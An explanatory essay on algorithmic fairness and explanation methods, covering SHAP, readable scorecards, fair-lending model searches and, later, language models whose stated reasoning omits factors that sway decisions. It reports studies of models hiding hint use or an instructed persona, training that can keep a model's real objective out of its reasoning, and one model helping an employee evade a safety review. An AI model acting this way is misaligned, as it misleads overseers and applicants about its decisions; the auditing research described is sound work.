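*GRANITE* (2026) names correlations and interactions between inputs as the two main sources of disagreement between explanation methods. The postcode example shows the effect of correlations. For an interaction, suppose a model gives a score of 1 to applicants who have both a degree and a licence, and 0 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have each qualification, independently, so the average score is 0.25. For an applicant with both, SHAP splits the 0.75 difference from the average equally, giving each qualification 0.375. Another method removes one input at a time and measures how far the expected score falls. Losing either qualification lowers it from 1 to 0.5, so this method gives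 each 0.5. Both results are correct, because the two methods measure different things.

Explanations can also differ because the models differ, even when their predictions match. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applied the same explanation method to different models that made the same prediction. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, SHAP's rankings had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while models based on decision trees often disagreed with additive formulas like the insurer's. In one example, both types rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason was prior convictions in one and age in the other.

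SHAP can still be right about both models. Two models can make the same decision with different scores, and they can respond differently to the altered cases that SHAP feeds them. The lender that scored people by postcode and the one that scored them by ethnicity agreed about every real applicant, but their explanations should differ. A company's choice of model therefore partly determines the reason a rejected person hears, even when that choice doesn't affect the rejection.

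Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A lender that sends SHAP values to a regulator should at least state which population it compared the applicant with and how it filled in the missing inputs. Otherwise, the regulator couldn't tell whether a SHAP value of zero for ethnicity was evidence that the model didn't use ethnicity.

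### Do people notice unfairness in an explanation?

An accurate attribution helps only if people can understand it. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested this with 818 people, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants looked at charts explaining a model that used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend whether to approve loans. In a test, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

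Each participant saw seven scenarios. Three were about men, three were about women, and one compared a man and a woman who were identical except for their sex but got different decisions. After each scenario, participants answered questions about how the model had reached its decision, whether it was fair and how much they trusted it. The researchers ran eleven surveys that differed in the chart or in the model. In the first six, they compared popular charts, including those of LIME and SHAP, using the same contributions in each so that only the presentation differed.

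People who understood the charts better trusted the model slightly less (correlation −0.28), and perceived bias appeared to explain this. Each extra point of understanding was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Together, these amount to about 0.63 fewer points of trust per point of understanding. Once the researchers controlled for perceived bias, understanding had no significant effect on trust.

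Those figures are correlations, and people who read charts carefully may simply be more sceptical. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran three experiments that changed either the chart or the model. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart states each input's effect explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
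| Fairer model, same type of chart | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Same model, chart designed to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first two results are encouraging, because people lost trust in an unfair model when they could see how it worked, and they trusted a fairer model more. The third is a warning, because a different chart made people trust the same biased model more but hardly changed their understanding of it. A company that wants its customers' trust therefore has a reason to choose the less revealing chart.

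Bias was fairly easy to notice in the experiment because sex appeared by name among the inputs. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because it listed sex and age. If a chart showed only a postcode, viewers would have to know who lives there to recognize bias, and the study did not test whether they would make that connection. Participants also trusted the model much more when they expected it to approve them, or agreed that it should turn them down, so a company can't rely on satisfied customers to report unfairness to others.

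### Explanations that serve some groups worse

Explanations may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, reports earlier research that found systematically lower explanation quality for demographic minorities. Suppose simple formulas like LIME's match a lender's model in 95% of cases for group A and 80% for group B, and group A makes up 90% of customers. The lender could truthfully report an overall match rate of 93.5%, although one explanation in five would be wrong for group B. Reporting the rate for each group would reveal the problem.

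An accurate explanation can reveal unequal treatment that the decisions alone do not show. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Approval rates would not show this difference, yet the first applicant would be closer to a refusal if their debts grew.

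Explanations can also recommend changes that are harder for one group to make, even when every explanation is accurate. In the insurer's formula, an applicant needs 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 extra years of experience to make up for an employment gap. With a gap on 40% of women's applications and 10% of men's, women need an average of eight extra months and men need two.

All of this assumes the company is trying to explain its model honestly, but Popoola and Sheppard also report that developers can deliberately design such explanations to hide a model's reliance on a protected trait.

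## Readable models and the choice among equally accurate ones

A company can avoid the problems of attribution by using a model that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that decisions with serious consequences should rest on such models rather than on opaque ones explained afterwards.

### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

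Some explanation methods, including LIME, fit a second model that imitates the original. Rudin points out that the imitation can't be perfect, because if it were, the company could use it in place of the original. If the two models give the same output in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the people who receive these explanations can't tell which ones are wrong.

An imitation can also match a model's predictions while relying on different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that age and criminal history are correlated with race. The race term in the formula could therefore have captured nonlinear effects of age, even if COMPAS never used race.

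This objection is weaker against methods that don't imitate the model. Anyone who can run the insurer's model can check the claim that 4.4 years of experience would have been enough for an interview, and will find it either true or false.

Rudin also argues that people make more mistakes when using complicated models. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks have a 1% chance of entering each fact wrongly, the chance of at least one error in a file is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, compared with 3% for a model that uses three facts.

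As an alternative, Rudin presents a model that needs only age, sex and the number of past offences. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On data from Broward County, Florida, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS. A program found the rules by making the following sum as small as possible:

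share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one error per hundred cases.

### A scorecard for one applicant

A scorecard assigns whole-number points to a few facts and adds them up. The insurer's formula converts easily because all its weights are multiples of 0.1. Multiplying the weights by ten gives the points, and the threshold of 0.65 becomes 17 points.

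| Fact | Points | The rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Each full year of experience | 3 | 12 |
| Industry certificate | 8 | 8 |
| Employment gap | −5 | −5 |
| Total | | 15 |

The applicant can see that they were two points short, that the gap lost them five points, and that another year of experience would be enough. They can also check the insurer's arithmetic.

Simpler points are easier to remember but can change decisions. If the insurer divided its original weights by 0.4 and rounded them to 1, 2 and −1, a gap would cancel one year of experience instead of 1.67 years. Rudin warns that rounding an ordinary formula this way tends to make it less accurate. Newer programs search for good whole-number points from the start, which takes much more computation.

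### Generalised additive models

The scorecard assumes that the tenth year of experience is worth as much as the first. A generalised additive model drops this assumption by replacing each weight with a curve:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant and each f is a curve learned from the data. The company can print each curve as a graph. Suppose the insurer's curve for experience gives 0.8 at two years, 1.2 at four and 1.3 at ten. The applicant with four years, a certificate and a gap still has a z of −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5. But someone with ten years now gets 1.3 for experience, instead of the 3.0 given by the old formula.

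Many recent versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as a coloured map. The insurer's model might subtract 0.5 for a gap if the applicant has less than three years' experience, and only 0.1 otherwise. The applicant's z would then be 0.9 and the score 0.71, which is enough for an interview.

Such models are harder to read than they sound. A model with 20 inputs has 190 possible pairs, and Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the maps learned for these pairs are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or to check against what experts know. Koike therefore forces every map into a simple hill-like shape. On six datasets, this came close to the accuracy of the irregular maps.

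A graph can also show where the model has no data to support its predictions. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) plots its model's curves over the training data, and some curves bend sharply in regions that contain no data. An auditor who saw such a bend in the insurer's experience curve would know not to trust that part of the curve.

### What readability costs in accuracy

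Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth when the inputs are meaningful, such as income or years of experience. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

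Later comparisons mostly support a weaker claim. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets, and the readable models usually lost. Based on its ratings, a leading boosted-tree model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, should beat a well-known additive model on about 80% of datasets, and the additive model should beat a linear formula on about 88%.

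Those percentages show how often a model won, but not by how much. Results on four of the datasets, after the researchers tuned each model's settings, show how much the margins vary.

| Prediction | Linear formula | Additive model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default (AUC) | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 |
| Customers who leave (AUC) | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 |
| Airline passengers' satisfaction (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
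| Noise from an aerofoil (error, lower is better) | 4.75 | 1.96 | 1.33 |

A bank predicting credit-card default would lose almost no accuracy by using the additive model, but a good deal by using a plain linear formula. An engineer predicting noise would lose much more. A company therefore can't rely on an average and has to test readable models on its own data. It should try several, because *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions.

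Additive models may have an advantage when new cases differ from the training data, as when a lender enters a new market. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a region from each dataset, trained on the rest and tested on the missing region. Their additive model lost less accuracy than a boosted-tree model on 18 of the 22 datasets they compared. This is encouraging, but two datasets account for more than half of the average advantage and none of the tests involved yes-or-no decisions, so it is not yet evidence about hiring or credit approval.

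Meanwhile, opaque models have improved. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), neural networks trained in advance for use on many tables have overtaken boosted trees on small and medium-sized datasets. In a comparison of 300 datasets, Dimitriadis and colleagues' additive model ranked 11th of 29 at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories.

Rudin proposes that companies selling an opaque model for important decisions should at least have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A bank with the figures above would then have to explain why raising the AUC from 0.783 to 0.785 justifies a model its customers can't read. A stricter proposal would ban the opaque model whenever a readable one performs equally well. Rudin accepts that applying this ban too broadly could discourage companies from building useful systems.

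### Text and images

Rudin's argument works best when each input already means something to a person. A single pixel means little by itself, and the meaning of a word in a CV often depends on the words around it. Deep neural networks are generally the most accurate models where data is plentiful, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), and Rudin acknowledges their large advantage on images. Researchers can make some steps of an image model readable, for example by having it compare parts of a picture with known cases, but they can't write out a language model as a scorecard.

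Explanations added after a model is built can still be useful. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. Rudin concedes that even an explanation of an opaque model would have exposed this problem.

An employer could also use a language model to extract years of experience and certificates from each CV, and a scorecard to turn them into a decision. Applicants could then check and correct the extracted facts. The extraction step would still be opaque and could miss qualifications more often for one group than another, but the employer could measure this difference by comparing the extracted facts with the CVs.

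### Three models with the same accuracy

When several models predict equally well, a company can choose among them for readability or for other qualities. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that there are often many equally accurate ways to select people, some with a greater disparate impact than others.

This is possible because accuracy depends on how many mistakes a model makes, regardless of whom they affect. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the insurer, and 50 of each would earn a good rating. The insurer trains three models with different inputs. Each model selects 100 people for interviews, including 20 who would not earn a good rating, and rejects 20 who would, so all three are 80% accurate.

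| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good men rejected | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Other men accepted | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Men interviewed | 60 | 54 | 50 |
| Good women rejected | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Other women accepted | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Women interviewed | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

An insurer that looked only at accuracy might pick model A, which fails the four-fifths rule, instead of model C, which is equally accurate.

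The room for choice shrinks as models become more accurate. With 40 mistakes, the ratio could be as low as 0.43, if every wrongly accepted applicant were a man and every wrongly rejected one a woman. With ten mistakes it could not fall below 0.82, and with none there would be no choice. Whether training produces models across the whole range depends on the data, so the insurer has to search for them.

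The insurer also has to check the model it chooses on new applicants. With samples this small, a model that treats men and women alike on average would show a gap of seven points or more about a third of the time. If the insurer tried 1,000 models and kept the one with the best ratio, some of the improvement would probably be due to chance.

Under US disparate-impact law, a company that justifies its model can still lose a case if a less harmful alternative would serve as well. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) observes that plaintiffs have rarely been able to find such an alternative, and companies have had little reason to look. It argues that multiplicity makes a less discriminatory model available in nearly all cases, so companies should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find one. "Nearly all" is a strong claim, since the number of alternatives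 depends on the task and on how much accuracy the company is willing to lose.

### How US lenders search in practice

Lenders have the longest experience with such searches. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people in and around US finance. By main role, 11 were engineers, 10 worked for third parties such as vendors, 7 were lawyers and 7 were regulators.

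Everyone interviewed at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated team. These teams typically start by rating a model's risk, which is highest for models that approve or price loans. They then review the model's inputs. Some keep a red list of forbidden inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need more analysis and a green list of inputs clearly related to credit. For the riskiest models, they also compare outcomes between groups, using measures such as the selection-rate ratio. They usually rely on estimates of race for these comparisons.

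Lenders interpret the results differently. One compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate and considered the model low-risk if it didn't widen the historical gap. This effectively assumes that "what you see is what you get". Another often skipped statistical testing when a model used only ordinary credit data.

When a team finds a disparity, it most often uses "drop-one" analysis, removing one input, retraining the model and checking whether the gap narrows. This method is weak when several inputs carry the same information, like the district, college and type of bank account in the earlier example, because the remaining ones still reveal the applicant's group. A few lenders instead trained thousands of models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

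That tolerance largely determines what a search can find. For the credit-card data above, a tolerance of 1% would allow any model with an AUC of at least 0.777, including the readable one. Some lenders allowed no loss. One interviewee described modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful, and another pointed out that lenders let models deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining them. The business side usually makes the final decision and can reject the fairer model.

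### Why lenders avoid demographic data

The academic methods that reduce disparities most effectively usually require data on each person's group during training. Many lenders fear that using race in this way, even to help a disadvantaged group, would be disparate treatment, so they keep demographic data away from the people who build the models. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but weren't allowed to see the analysis showing the problem. Another lender let modellers run an automatic bias test but limited the number of runs, in case repeated testing revealed demographic information indirectly.

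The interviewees generally believed that complex models would require academic methods, and one called drop-one an "old school" method that no longer works. They held back from using academic methods because of legal risk and because regulators had not explicitly approved them. Black and colleagues suggest that a thorough legal and technical review would find many of these methods less risky than lenders think.

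As a compromise, some lenders train many models without demographic data and use that data only to compare the finished models. The insurer would choose model C in the same way. At one firm, the legal and compliance staff approved this approach because the demographic data did not directly influence any model.

Interviewees said they did this work mainly because regulators examined them regularly, and much less because they feared lawsuits. The interviews took place before the federal consumer-finance regulator removed disparate-impact liability from its main credit rule, so lenders may now search less. The sample included no small lenders or state regulators, and interviewees may have described their employers' practices favourably. The interviews are good evidence of the methods in use and the obstacles to better ones, but they can't show how common each method is or how much discrimination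 it prevents.

### A readable model with a biased target

A readable model may still have a biased target, such as the managers' ratings behind the insurer's scorecard. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another readable method, warns that the rules the method learns may reflect bias or measurement flaws.

A biased target also distorts the search for alternatives, because "equally accurate" means equally good at predicting that target. Suppose managers gave poor ratings to ten of the 100 women even though they did good work, and a model rejects all ten. If the insurer changes the model to accept them, its decisions improve, but its measured accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. An employer that tolerates only a 1% or 2% loss of accuracy would reject the better model.

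Rudin replies that bias is much easier to detect and debate in a readable model. Anyone who reads the three rules for predicting arrests can see that one of them applies only to men. An applicant who reads the scorecard can ask why parental leave should cancel more than a year and a half of experience. Rudin also mentions a scoring system from 1928 that predicted a higher risk for a prisoner who was a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Readers can find the prejudice in this system without any special method, but its readability did not prevent the designers from including it.

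The reply is stronger for inputs and weights than for targets. A readable version of the hospital model might have given points for last year's medical costs, which would look reasonable in a programme for people with complex needs. Obermeyer and colleagues would still have needed records of patients' health to find the problem. A company that publishes a scorecard should therefore also state what the points predict. If the insurer disclosed that its points predict a manager's rating after one year, applicants could at least ask for evidence that the ratings are fair.

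## What the model's stated reasons leave out

Anyone can ask a language model for its reasons, even though nobody can write the model out as a scorecard. Before answering, many models produce step-by-step text called stated reasoning, or chain of thought. An employer could read this text to learn why a model turned down an applicant, and might even send it to the applicant.

A model generates its stated reasons in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached the decision. They need to be tested, but researchers often don't do this. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought and estimated that 21.7% relied on stated reasoning as a true account of how the model works. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

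Barez and colleagues call stated reasoning faithful if it meets these conditions:

- Each step matters, so that reversing a step could change the answer.
- The answer depends on the reasoning, which was not written to fit an answer the model had already settled on.
- The reasoning includes every important cause.
- The steps are sound, although a faithful account of bad reasoning would have to be an exception.

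When a model discriminates, the main problem with its stated reasons is that they omit causes. A model could give three true reasons for rejecting a candidate and leave out a fourth that made the difference. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut, in which information passes from the prompt to the answer without going through the reasoning. A candidate's name on a CV could affect the decision in this way.

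### Hints that models follow but don't mention

The simplest test is to add something to the prompt that could influence the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position. In a later experiment, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations cited its influence about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

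Some models write their reasoning separately from the reply the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 such models had followed a misleading hint. The reasoning and the reply diverged in 55.4% of cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 19.6% to 94.7%. An applicant who sees only the reply may therefore get a different account from the one in the company's logs.

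Asking a model directly may not reveal how it reached an answer. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying digits from one column to the next.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether models have special knowledge of what causes their behaviour. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's behaviour from the same data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The result may not hold for larger models, but it gives no reason to trust a model's account of itself over an outsider's.

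Stated reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer, as in a difficult maths problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the causal role of reasoning to the difficulty of the task. But a model can accept or reject a CV without writing any steps. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the final answer tended to be less faithful to the reasoning when the model was less certain of its answer, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.80. This matters in hiring because a name is most likely to change the decision when the candidate is borderline.

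### A search for unmentioned factors

An employer also needs to find causes that nobody planted. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated this search in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), using only a model's inputs and outputs.

Let c be a factor such as religious affiliation. For each application x, software writes a version x⁺ that adds or strengthens the factor and a version x⁻ that removes or reverses it. D⁺ is the set of applications for which the model approves only x⁺, and D⁻ the set for which it approves only x⁻. Together they are the discordant pairs. The factor is an "unverbalized bias" if it meets both parts of this definition:

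1. **Influence:** D⁺ and D⁻ differ in size by more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test.
2. **Non-mention:** the model cites the factor as a reason in no more than a share τ of the discordant pairs.

As a formula, the second part is

Σ V / |D⁺ ∪ D⁻| ≤ τ

where V is 1 if the reasoning for either version cites the factor and 0 otherwise. Arcuschin and colleagues set τ at 0.3. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as "not a factor" does.

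The search has six steps:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten clusters with similar content and picks three from each.
2. A language model reads those 30 applications, but not the decisions, and proposes factors that might sway a biased person. It also writes instructions for adding and removing each factor.
3. A second model writes the paired versions. A third rates up to 100 pairs per factor, and the factor is dropped unless at least 75% of them change little else.
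4. The model under test judges the original applications. The search drops any factor it cites in more than 30% of its answers.
5. The model judges the paired versions, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number at each stage. The search drops factors cited in more than 30% of discordant pairs and tests the rest for influence.
6. Testing of a factor stops early if the evidence is already very strong, or if the chance of reaching significance falls below 1%.

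The search also has to correct for the number of factors it tests. With 100 factors, dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 100 gives 0.0005 for each, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. Checking the results repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely, so the threshold is stricter at early stages. Halfway through the data, a factor with a final threshold of 0.0005 would need a p-value of about one in a million to pass.

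### One sentence about religion

In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer. It reviewed two versions of an application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It didn't mention religion in either case.

A single matched pair like this one proves little, so the evidence comes from all 2,500 applications. The model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 more times. That difference could arise, for example, if 222 decisions flipped in favour of the minority religion and 129 flipped against it. The p-value was about one in a million. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped decisions, well below the 30% limit, so religion met both parts of the definition.

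Another pair shows why reading the reasoning for a single application is not enough. A janitor applied for a loan, stating an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude found the income suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan. A compliance officer who saw only the rejection would probably find it sensible. Across 1,490 applications, the model favoured the minority versions by 6.0 points and cited ethnicity in 1.7% of flipped decisions.

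### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 hiring inputs, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table shows the factors that shifted the models' decisions but did not appear in their stated reasons.

| Task | Favoured version | Models affected | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Cues associated with Black Americans | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
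| Hiring | Fluent in Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Female | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority race or ethnicity | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Other researchers, working by hand with the same CVs, had already found that sex and race affected hiring decisions, so finding these effects again is evidence that the search works. The direction of the effects also agrees with Gao and colleagues' audit, in which most recent models favoured women and Black names. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that post-training may have overcorrected for older biases, but they did not test this. All the hiring decisions were for software engineering jobs, so the results may differ for other jobs.

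The effects of Spanish, good English and formal writing were new. In one pair of applications with the same facts, the applicant wanted $73,937 for a holiday. Gemma 3 27B called the holiday a "significant red flag" when the application was chatty, but approved the loan when it was formal. A lender using this model could penalise people for their education or national origin even if neither was an input.

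The Spanish result is harder to interpret. An employer might value a second language, although the job description didn't ask for one. In a follow-up on four other models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German made little difference. This hints that the models were responding to ethnicity rather than language skills. But each comparison used only 200 pairs, none of the effects remained statistically significant after correction, and the follow-up did not include the model that had shown the original effect.

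Most of these shifts are too small to violate the four-fifths rule. A gap of 3.7 percentage points passes whenever the favoured group's approval rate is above 18.5%. Some of the largest effects are missing from the table because they appeared in the models' stated reasons. In one hiring test, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, and 79% of the model's answers mentioned it.

A model can therefore have few unmentioned biases simply because it mentions more factors. In admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast often inferred race from names and wrote that an applicant "adds diversity value". The search dropped 69 of 79 factors for Grok before testing their influence, and found no unmentioned biases. That result is weak evidence about whether Grok treated applicants equally.

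### Does training a model to reason help?

Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, mentioned planted hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the more conventional DeepSeek-V3. Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models built on the same base, one with reasoning training and one without, and found no such improvement for biases that nobody had planted. Their search for unmentioned biases dropped 97.0% of significant factors for the reasoning model and 97.2% for the other because the models cited them, leaving three unmentioned biases in each.

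The difference may arise because a planted hint is easier to recognise and describe than a preference for formal prose. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) likewise found that models mention subtle biases much less than explicit ones.

A company can also instruct a model to hide what influences its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a radical Republican. The model's rate of agreement with the statements rose by 32 points, and it mentioned the role in 48% of the relevant answers. When they also told it to conceal the role, the shift was 39 points and it never mentioned the role in those answers. The model is old, but the experiment shows that an auditor who reads only the reasoning could miss an instruction written by the company.

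### Where the search can go wrong

The paired versions are sometimes unrealistic or differ in more than one way. In the religion example, software gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant named Miguel Garcia. Attempts to lengthen or shorten CVs also added or removed achievements, so a preference for the longer version could have been reasonable. The quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for such reasons, but some flawed pairs probably remained. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand on a five-point scale, and 80% of the scores were within one point of the AI judge's.

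The quality check can also remove factors that matter. One proposed test of age bias in hiring changed the candidates' work history along with their apparent age, and the check rejected all of its sampled pairs. Dropping the test was right, but it means that a factor goes untested when software can't isolate it.

An AI judge also decides whether the reasoning cites a factor. On 100 examples labelled by two of the researchers, it agreed with them 84% of the time. When they disagreed, the judge more often marked a factor as cited when the researchers had not, which would make the search miss unmentioned biases more often than report false ones. The judge can also overlook indirect references, such as praise for an activity associated with one group. The 30% limit on citation rates is arbitrary, but only 8.2% of the factors checked on flipped decisions had rates between 20% and 40%, so moving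 the limit slightly would change few results.

To check the whole method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply particular biases, some secretly and some openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly. It is less reliable at finding every bias that a model has without being instructed. In five runs on one model's loan decisions, it found a gender bias each time but a bias towards ethnic minorities only twice. A single run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden bias, and more runs cannot detect a factor that the first model never proposes.

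To address this last problem, Karvonen and colleagues use software that looks for surprising behaviour in a model's answers and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model helped an employee evade a safety review because it had been instructed to be "direct, honest, and bold". This search doesn't require a list of factors, but it works only when the behaviour looks odd, and a single rejected loan application usually doesn't.

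Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift caused by a factor, whether or not the shift is unfair or illegal. For example, a bank has a good reason to prefer applicants with a reliable income, even if the model leaves income out of its stated reasons, but it may not have a good reason to prefer applications written in formal prose.

### Do critics hold machines to a double standard?

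People also give reasons that were not the causes of their decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence of this and worry that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, summarises their argument:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
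2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from them.
3. The demand is therefore a mistake.

The first premise is plausible. A recruiter who prefers men might reject a woman for "lacking leadership experience" and believe that is the reason, much as Claude's reasoning cited the janitor's income. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest people object more to opaque algorithms than to human decision-makers because they wrongly think they understand how humans decide.

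Hill rejects the second premise, arguing that people are opaque in fairly stable and familiar ways, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. AI systems may therefore discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. The search partly supports this, since only one model showed the preference for Spanish. But most of the search's findings concerned sex and race, which any auditor would check first. Hill also overstates how uniform people are. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, some employers favoured men and others favoured women.

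Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models' explanations to a higher standard than people's. First, documents and professional licensing provide a check on what people say in important decisions, while users often accept a model's reasoning unchecked. Second, training can teach a model to keep its real objective out of its reasoning, even if the developer didn't intend this, and people don't normally receive such training. Third, it would be wrong to inspect people's thoughts at will, but it is acceptable for researchers to inspect a model's internals. The first reason supports checking models, but not expecting perfect explanations from them. The third shows that a higher standard is permissible, but not that companies owe it to anyone.

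Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also argue that a double standard is justified in some situations. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, makes an argument that doesn't depend on one. On this view, people need to know what causes important decisions so that they can plan their lives, whether a person or a machine decides. Someone who learns that they were turned down for a job because of weak references can look for better ones. The applicant who wanted a holiday loan would conclude from the stated reasoning that they had to give up the holiday, when rewriting the letter would have been enough. A human loan officer who gave the same false reason would do the same harm.

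Vaassen's argument is the most convincing of these because it doesn't depend on machines being worse than people. The argument is weaker for causes applicants can't change, such as ethnicity, but they still need to know about those to complain.

Even if we can't reasonably expect a model to write down everything that influenced it, a company can still test the model's stated reasons that the company passes on. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that a search covering 1,000 applications and 100 factors would cost roughly $80 to $200 to prepare and $10 to $350 for each model tested.

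## Looking for bias inside the model

Anyone with a copy of a language model can examine its activations, the numbers it computes between reading an application and answering. These may encode an applicant's race even when the model's decisions look fair and its stated reasoning never mentions race. Researchers can also change the activations to test whether a decision depends on them.

### Finding the direction for a trait

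A language model splits text into short pieces and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every piece. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, but many concepts correspond roughly to a direction, meaning a combination of the numbers that rises or falls with how strongly the concept is present.

Suppose the insurer screens CVs with a language model whose activations consist of only two numbers. CVs with men's names average (3, 5), and the same CVs with women's names average (−1, 5). The difference is (4, 0), which, scaled to a length of 1, gives the direction for sex, u = (1, 0). A CV's position along this direction, called its projection, is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in u. A CV with activations of (2.4, 7) has a projection of 2.4 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 2.4, which is closer to the men's average of 3 than to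 the women's average of −1.

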